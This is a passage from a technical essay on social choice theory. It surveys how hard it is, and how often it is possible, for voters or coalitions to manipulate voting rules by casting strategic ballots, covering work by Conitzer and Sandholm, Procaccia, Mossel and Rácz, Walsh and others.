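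Faliszewski and Procaccia still call it the "more controversial" of the two conditions. Procaccia and Rosenschein, in *Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators*, object that the experiments draw ballots from a single family of distributions, that the numbers of manipulators and options are tiny compared with the number of voters, and that the paper offers few theoretical guarantees. (Their own theorems, for a wide range of distributions, also suggest that manipulation is usually easy.)

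Conitzer and Sandholm conceded that other distributions might give different results, though they thought this unlikely for reasonable ones. They argued that there is little point in constructing an artificial distribution to which the theorem doesn't apply, because election organisers can't choose how voters' preferences are distributed.

This result suggests that we can't design a reasonable rule that is usually hard to manipulate, but it doesn't show that real voters are independent, like Condorcet's judges. Real voters form blocs, and three blocs of similar size could keep three options close together however many people vote. The experiments with p = 0.5 help a little, because the conditions still hold in most manipulable elections when there is no correct ranking, but those voters are independent too. For veto, *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (2009) looked at weighted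 coalitions and found hard cases only in rather artificial, deadlocked elections.

### Ways around the theorem

Conitzer and Sandholm consider several kinds of rule that their theorem does not cover. The first kind occasionally elects an option that did badly in the vote, which increases the number of possible winners. Electing a weak option is undesirable, but it might be acceptable if it happens rarely and makes the rule hard to manipulate.

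The choice of a weak option has to involve real randomness. A deterministic rule could scramble the ballots into a number and use it to elect a weak option in about 1% of profiles. But with six options, a manipulator has 720 possible ballots and can run the rule on each. About seven would elect a weak option, so if she likes that option, she can find a useful lie within seconds.

If the organisers draw real lots, they can remove the incentive to lie altogether, as the random-pair rule does. But that rule seldom elects a Condorcet winner when there are many options, so Conitzer and Sandholm suggest looking for randomized rules that elect good options more often, even if voters could sometimes, with difficulty, manipulate them.

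A second way to prevent manipulation is to let the election decide more than the winner. If voters can pay money, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism charges each of them for the loss their vote causes the others. Voting honestly is then their best strategy, as long as they can put a money value on each outcome. Without payments, an election can use what Conitzer and Sandholm call the banishing rule, which elects the same winner as an ordinary rule and then sends every pivotal voter to another country, where the result no longer matters to them. A voter is pivotal if, given everyone else's ballots, changing her own could change the winner.

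No voter gains by lying under the banishing rule. Whether a voter is pivotal depends only on the other ballots, so lying can't change that. If she isn't pivotal, she can't change the winner, and if she is, she won't care who won.

The seven-voter election shows the drawback of this rule. Under plurality, a wins on the tie-break. The rule banishes the three a,b,c voters and the seventh voter, because each of them could have made b win by switching to b. The three b,c,a voters couldn't have changed the result, so they remain, with their last choice, a, as the winner.

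Suppose a rule treats all n voters alike, and one option wins when everyone casts ballot r while another wins when everyone casts ballot s. Then for some set of ballots, more than half of the voters are pivotal, meaning that each could change the winner by changing only their own ballot. To see why, start with everyone casting s and switch the voters to r one at a time. At some step, when the number of r ballots goes from i to i + 1, the winner changes. Just before that step, any of the n − i voters casting s could change the winner by switching to r. Just after it, any of the i + 1 voters casting r could change the winner back by switching to s. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so at least one of them is more than half of n.

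The banishing rule is also odd in that no voter can affect her own welfare, so a careless or malicious ballot is just as good for her as an honest one.

The third way around this result is to use a rule that is hard to run, since Find-Two-Winners has to run the rule itself. Many such rules exist. Kemeny's rule, for example, uses the ranking that agrees with the voters on as many pairwise comparisons as possible, and finding the winner is NP-hard. But the organisers also need to find the winner, and if they have a program that does so in reasonable time, a manipulator can use it too, with at most m runs for m options. Conitzer and Sandholm consider this approach unpromising.

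### What a version for randomized rules would need

The theorem concerns rules that return one winner for each profile, so it doesn't apply directly to rules such as plurality with a preliminary round whose pairings the organisers draw at random after the vote. Extending it to such rules would mean changing the goal, the two conditions and the assumption that the rule is easy to run.

Under a randomized rule, manipulators choose between lotteries over candidates instead of between winners. Ranking the candidates isn't enough to compare lotteries, so manipulators also need a utility for each candidate. A natural goal is then to find ballots whose expected utility is close to the highest they can achieve.

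Requiring exactly two possible lotteries would be too strict. If a coin breaks ties under plurality, the seventh voter can produce three lotteries, since she can elect a for certain, elect b for certain, or leave the two tied. But only the chances of a and b change, so she only has to decide which she prefers and make its chance as large as possible. This suggests requiring instead that the manipulators can move probability only between two options, x and y, and that each has its highest possible chance when every manipulator ranks it first and the other last.

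An algorithm can then test one lottery for each ordered pair of options, m(m − 1) in total, and keep the lottery with the highest expected utility. One of these lotteries is the best because, when probability shifts only between x and y, expected utility rises steadily with the chance of whichever option the manipulators prefer.

The condition can also hold approximately. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and the changes in the other options' chances never add up to more than δ. If the manipulators prefer y to x, the algorithm tests ballots that give y its highest possible chance. Any further gain must come from the other options, so it can't exceed δ.

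One example is the rule that elects each option with probability proportional to its squared plurality score. In the seven-voter election, c wins with probability 1/19 if the seventh voter puts c first and zero otherwise. If she compares only putting b first with putting a first, she loses at most 1/19, or about 0.05.

If a rule gives nearly all the probability to the leading options, the scores separate as before, and large elections should usually meet these conditions. If it spreads probability widely, the argument fails. Under the Borda-proportional rule, the seventh voter's six ballots lead to six different lotteries, and swapping two neighbouring options on a ballot moves the same amount of probability however far apart their scores are. That rule is strategyproof, so no voter can gain by lying, but under some other rules that spread probability widely, voters can.

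If a voting rule starts with a randomly drawn preliminary round, a manipulator who can tip a single contest between x and y decides which of them reaches the main vote. The loser's supporters then vote for their next choice among the remaining options, which can change several other options' chances at once. This kind of rule is the most likely to be an exception to a randomized version of the theorem.

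The assumption about running the rule is less straightforward when the rule uses chance. Under a deterministic rule, manipulators can compute whatever the organisers can. Under a randomized rule, the organisers only have to make one draw, while the manipulators need to know the probabilities. Walsh and Xia point out this difference between their rules, which draw a sample of the ballots, and Kemeny's rule, which is hard to compute for organisers and manipulators alike. As with the random preliminary round, manipulators can remove much of the organisers' advantage by simulating the draw. With five options, about 33,000 simulated draws for each of the 20 ordered pairs are enough to find ballots at most 0.02 worse than the best of those tested, with 95% confidence.

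A randomized version would also matter for ordinary elections, because a voter who is unsure how others will vote faces a lottery even under a deterministic rule. Find-Two-Winners assumes that the manipulators know every other ballot. In *Complexity of Manipulating Elections with Few Candidates*, Conitzer and Sandholm proved that, under weak assumptions, if manipulation is hard for a weighted coalition with full information, it is also hard for a single ordinary voter who is uncertain about the other votes.

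## How often is a profitable lie available and easy to find?

An election can be safe from manipulation because no false ballot would help anyone, or because one would help but nobody can find it. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't show how often such a ballot exists or how hard it is to find, since it counts a rule as manipulable if even one profile is. *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (Sana, Wells and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem with Arrow's conditions, which a rule can also fail because of one corner case.

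Suppose a million voters choose among three options by plurality, and each voter is equally likely to hold any of the six rankings. One voter can gain by lying only if one extra vote for the runner-up would change the winner, which happens in about 0.15% of such elections. In those elections, a useful lie is easy to find. Anyone who ranks the third-placed option first and the runner-up second can elect the runner-up by voting for it. These voters make up a sixth of the electorate, and a third of the possible ballots put the runner-up first, so a random ballot from a random voter is a profitable lie one time in 18.

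A program that always answers "no lie will help" is therefore right in 99.85% of these elections, even though it never finds a profitable lie. The same caution applies to any result that counts how often a method gives the right answer.

### How large a coalition has to be

Voters who cooperate can overturn a larger lead than one voter can, so their power depends on how large leads usually are. In the random election, each voter is equally likely to raise a's lead over b by one vote, lower it by one or leave it unchanged. These changes mostly cancel out, so after n voters the lead is typically around √(2n/3), or 816 votes for a million voters. The winner's lead over the runner-up averages about 490. The table gives the chance that a coalition could change the winner by joining the million voters.

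| Size of the coalition | Chance that it could change the winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5% |
| 100 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 89% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% |

The change happens at a coalition size of around 1,000, the square root of the number of voters, n. Procaccia and Rosenschein proved that coalitions much smaller than √n can almost never change the winner under any positional scoring rule, if the number of options is fixed, voters choose their ballots independently and each ballot is uncertain enough. *Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability* (Xia and Conitzer, 2008) extended the result to rules under which each ballot contributes several scores and the winner depends only on the order of the totals. These rules include Copeland, maximin and single transferable vote.

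Coalitions much larger than √n almost always decide the election, but only if at least two options tie for the highest expected score. Suppose each voter picks a with probability 34%, and b and c with probability 33% each. With a million voters, a's expected lead is 10,000 votes, and chance typically changes it by only about 800. A coalition of 5,000 has practically no influence here, although 3,000 were enough when the options were equally popular. To have influence in an election with a clear favourite, a coalition has to make up at least a fixed share of the electorate, however many people vote.

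Manipulable elections are common if coalitions can be any size. In *How the Size of a Coalition Affects Its Chances*, Slinko reports that as the number of voters grows, the share of random three-option elections that some coalition can manipulate tends to 7/24 for plurality, 3/16 for Copeland and about 1/2 for Borda. These comparisons may not hold with more options, because Pritchard and Wilson (2009) found that positional rules resist manipulation quite differently with five or six options than with three or four.

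In *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012) proved that, for all the rules in Xia and Conitzer's class, the chance that a coalition of c√n voters can change the winner rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as c grows. They assume that voters draw their rankings independently from one distribution, that every ranking has some minimum probability, and that every option has at least a fixed chance of winning.

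The result for large coalitions holds for any rule that treats voters alike. Since every option has a fixed chance of winning, changing about √n ballots is usually enough to elect it, and a coalition much larger than √n has enough members with each ranking to make those changes. The result for small coalitions holds for sensible rules, but not for every rule that treats voters alike. For example, a rule could number the options, add up the numbers of all the voters' first choices, divide by m and elect the option that matches the remainder. Any single voter could then elect any option by changing their first choice.

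In many hard computing problems, the hardest instances occur where the answer switches abruptly from almost always yes to almost always no. The smooth rise here suggests, but doesn't prove, that coalitions near √n don't face a similar cluster of hard cases when they search for a profitable lie.

### Lies chosen at random

Another group of theorems covers almost all deterministic rules, but assumes that all rankings are equally likely. Gibbard–Satterthwaite shows only that some profile is manipulable, while these theorems give a minimum share of profiles that are. A rule is ε-far from strategyproof if making it strategyproof would require changing its winner in at least a share ε of all profiles. Plurality with three options is about 1/3-far, because a strategyproof rule that isn't a dictatorship can elect at most two of the options.

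Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) show in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* that, with three options, a random false ballot from a random voter in a random profile succeeds with probability at least Cε⁶/n, where C is an extremely small constant. If the rule treats all options alike, the bound improves to C′ε²/n, with a more reasonable constant. A voter with three options has only six ballots to try, so these bounds have no implications yet for computational difficulty.

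*The Geometry of Manipulation* (Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel, 2009) covered four or more options for rules that treat options alike. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (Mossel and Rácz, 2011) then removed that condition, which excludes rules that break ties alphabetically and elections with an ineligible name on the ballot, such as the 2010 New York State Senate elections, in which a dead man received 828 votes.

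| Theorem | Deterministic rules it covers | Smallest share of profiles that one voter can manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| Isaksson and colleagues | four or more options, all treated alike | ε²/(10⁴n³m³⁰) |
| Mossel and Rácz | three or more options | ε¹⁵/(10³⁹n⁶⁷m¹⁶⁶) |

In both theorems, the voter only has to rearrange four neighbouring options on her ballot. With 100 options there are at most 97 × 24 = 2,328 such ballots, so a program that can run the rule can try them all.

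The proof represents each profile as a point, joined to the profiles that differ from it in one voter's ballot and coloured by its winner. A manipulable profile must lie on a border between colours. Not every border profile is manipulable, since majority rule between two options has such borders and nobody can manipulate it. But near a place where three colours meet, applying the ordinary Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to the small neighbourhood yields a manipulable profile. Most of the proof consists of showing that such places are numerous unless the rule is close to a dictatorship.

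For real electorates the bounds are tiny. With three options and a million voters, Mossel and Rácz's lower bound on the share of manipulable profiles is below 10⁻⁵²⁰ whatever ε is, while the true share for plurality is about 0.0015. The original theorem guarantees only one manipulable profile out of 6¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ in this case, a share below 10⁻⁷⁷⁸⁰⁰⁰. With four options, Mossel and Rácz's bound for rules that treat options alike is at most about 10⁻⁴⁰. They say that their bounds aren't tight and that they didn't try to optimise them. They aimed to show that the share shrinks no faster than a fixed power of n and m. Some decline with n is unavoidable, because under plurality one voter matters only when the leaders are practically tied.

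The probability in the theorems covers the random draw of the electorate as well as the lie, and a manipulator can change only the lie. So the usual reason computer scientists regard a chance like 1/n³ as significant, that about n³ attempts should be enough to succeed, doesn't quite apply here. Friedgut and colleagues also point out that useful lies could be easy for a few voters to find and out of reach for most.

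### Junta distributions

Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007), in *Junta Distributions and the Average-Case Complexity of Manipulating Elections*, tried to get around the choice of a random model. They wanted a deliberately difficult distribution of elections, so that a method that usually works there should usually work elsewhere too. In a junta distribution,

- the elections that can occur still form an NP-hard problem;
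- the answer to "can the coalition elect p?" is yes in a substantial share of cases and no in a substantial share;
- no election that can occur has a vanishingly small probability;
- any two of p's rivals are equally likely to take a given place on an honest ballot;
- p loses if all the manipulators vote alike.

They then give a simple method for coalitions with weighted votes. The manipulators vote in turn, and each ranks p first and the other options from the lowest current score to the highest, so that the strongest rival comes last. In the veto example from the previous section, four manipulators with weights 60, 52, 48 and 40 had to put exactly 100 against b and 100 against c. If they vote from heaviest to lightest, they put 60 against b, 52 and 48 against c, and 40 against b, an equal split. With weights 50, 50, 34, 33 and 33, an equal split also exists, but the method ends with 84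 against one rival and 116 against the other.

Procaccia and Rosenschein proved that, for rules such as Borda and veto with a fixed number of options, the method fails on only a small share of elections when they are drawn from one particular junta distribution or when scores are uniformly random.

The dispute is about what this implies for other elections. *On Approximating Optimal Weighted Lobbying* argues, with a construction based on logical formulas, that the first three conditions seem too weak by themselves. Suppose a distribution produces a hard formula once in n² cases and otherwise a trivial one, with the answer yes half the time. It meets all three conditions, and a program that solves the trivial formulas and guesses on the rest errs at most once in n² cases, but this doesn't show that logical formulas are usually easy. The paper also objects to the term "average-case complexity",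 because a program that is right on 99.9% of inputs may still have an enormous average running time if solving each of the remaining 0.1% takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

Procaccia and Rosenschein later conceded that nobody had formally established the link between junta distributions and others. I find a later result about the same method more persuasive because it doesn't depend on any distribution. Faliszewski and Procaccia report that, for Borda with equally weighted votes, whenever the method misses a successful manipulation, it would find one if the coalition had one more member. The method can therefore fail only when the coalition has the minimum size needed to succeed.

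### Where the hard elections are

Toby Walsh ran experiments to look for elections in which a profitable lie is hard to find. He studied single transferable vote, where finding one voter's best lie is NP-hard, and generated 1,000 elections for each setting, with up to 128 voters and 128 options. The best known method can take a number of steps that grows like 1.62ᵐ with m options, which is over 10²⁶ for 128 options. With the number of voters fixed, Walsh found growth of about 1.008ᵐ, which is a factor of less than 3 for 128 options. His program took three minutes on average for the largest elections, compared with almost two hours for an earlier program. The search was slow only when there were many voters as well as many options, and then a single voter could hardly ever change the result.

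The search was easier when voters resembled each other. When the second ballot had an even chance of copying the first, and later ballots resembled earlier ones in the same way, the growth fell to 1.001ᵐ. Walsh also used real votes from ten teams of scientists who ranked 32 possible trajectories for NASA's Mariner spacecraft and from a faculty hiring committee at the University of California, Irvine. The search was easy in these elections too, although he had to build the larger ones by reusing the same few ballots and duplicating options.

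His earlier experiments concerned weighted coalitions under veto with three options, with 10,000 elections per setting. In *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* he reports that a coalition of k voters facing n others can elect a chosen option with probability close to

1 − (2/3)e^(−k/√n).

With 10,000 other voters, the chance that a coalition can succeed is 40% with 10 members, 75% with 100 and 97% with 300. At every size, his program needed very little search to tell whether the coalition could succeed.

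He did find hard cases when he designed the election to be deadlocked. All the honest voters veto p, and the manipulators have exactly twice the honest voters' total weight, so p wins only if the manipulators split their weight perfectly between the two rivals. Deciding whether such a split exists is hardest when the largest possible weight is about 2ᵏ for k manipulators, for example 20 manipulators with weights of up to about a million. With much smaller weights there are many perfect splits, and with much larger ones there is almost never one. Adding one honest voter of similar weight who cast a random veto made the problem easy again.

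Walsh also gives a rough argument for why such cases are rare when votes are independent. When a coalition is large enough to matter, the rivals' totals are usually so far apart that it doesn't need to split its votes precisely. He estimates that the chance of a hard election shrinks at least as fast as 1/(√k × 2ᵏ), while trying every split takes about 2ᵏ steps. Hard elections therefore become rare faster than the search time grows, so they add little to the average.

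### Real voters

Faliszewski and Procaccia accept that the theorems rule out voting rules that are usually hard to manipulate when all rankings are equally likely, but argue that real votes have far more structure. In *Election Manipulation* (2012), Mossel and Rácz list extending the theorems to such votes as an open problem.

Structure in voters' preferences can make a profitable lie easier to find, or remove the reason to lie. Walsh (2011), in *Is computational complexity a barrier to manipulation?*, notes that manipulating veto with a weighted coalition is NP-hard in general but easy if preferences are single-peaked, because every voter then ranks one of the two options at the ends of the line last. But a plurality voter who expects others to share her tastes will think her favourite is among the leaders, so she has no reason to vote for another option.

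The theorems about finding lies also assume that manipulators know every other ballot. Carroll (2013), in *A Quantitative Approach to Incentives*, measures how much a voter can gain without this knowledge. Like Leung and colleagues, he assumes she treats the other ballots as independent draws from one distribution. A voting rule's susceptibility is the most she can expect to gain by lying, over all possible rankings, distributions and utilities between 0 and 1.

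Under plurality, a voter whose favourite can't win gains by lying only if the other two options tie among the other voters. If she thinks those two are equally popular, the chance of a tie among n other voters is about √(2/(πn)), or 0.0008 for a million voters. If she would pay $1,000 to have her second choice win instead of her last, the lie is worth at most 80 cents to her. That may justify a glance at the polls, which is all she needs under plurality. It wouldn't justify forecasting every round of a large election under single transferable vote, even if a computer could do the calculation in minutes, so a manipulation problem can deter her without being NP-hard.

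Carroll also proved a limit on how small the gain can be. According to Leung and colleagues, a version of McLennan's impossibility theorem holds for deterministic rules even if voters ignore gains that shrink faster than 1/n^1.5. For a million voters, 1/n^1.5 is one billionth, so there might be a rule that does better than plurality on this measure.

### What carries over to randomized rules

The √n theorems, the quantitative Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorems, the junta results and Walsh's experiments all concern deterministic rules. In the quantitative theorems, only the profile, the voter and the lie are random.

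These theorems can't extend to randomized rules unchanged. Random ballot isn't close to any dictatorship with a fixed dictator, yet no voter can gain by lying under it. A randomized version would have to use a rule's distance from Gibbard's strategyproof mixtures instead.

Counting manipulable profiles is also less informative when the rule uses chance. One such rule elects each option with probability proportional to its squared plurality score. Under this rule, a voter who ranks c,b,a and values b almost as much as c gains by voting for b whenever b has at least as many first places as c. Nearly every large election therefore contains voters who could gain by lying, but with a million voters the gain is at most about one millionth. Under plurality, one voter can manipulate only 0.15% of the random elections, but in those she can replace her worst outcome with one she values almost as much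 as her favourite.

The size of the gain is therefore a better measure for randomized rules, and Birrell and Pass set a limit on it. With a million voters, their version of plurality can keep every gain below about 0.0012, even for a voter who knows all the other ballots. Under ordinary plurality that voter could gain almost 1, and the expected gain is as small as 0.0008 only for a voter who doesn't know the other ballots.
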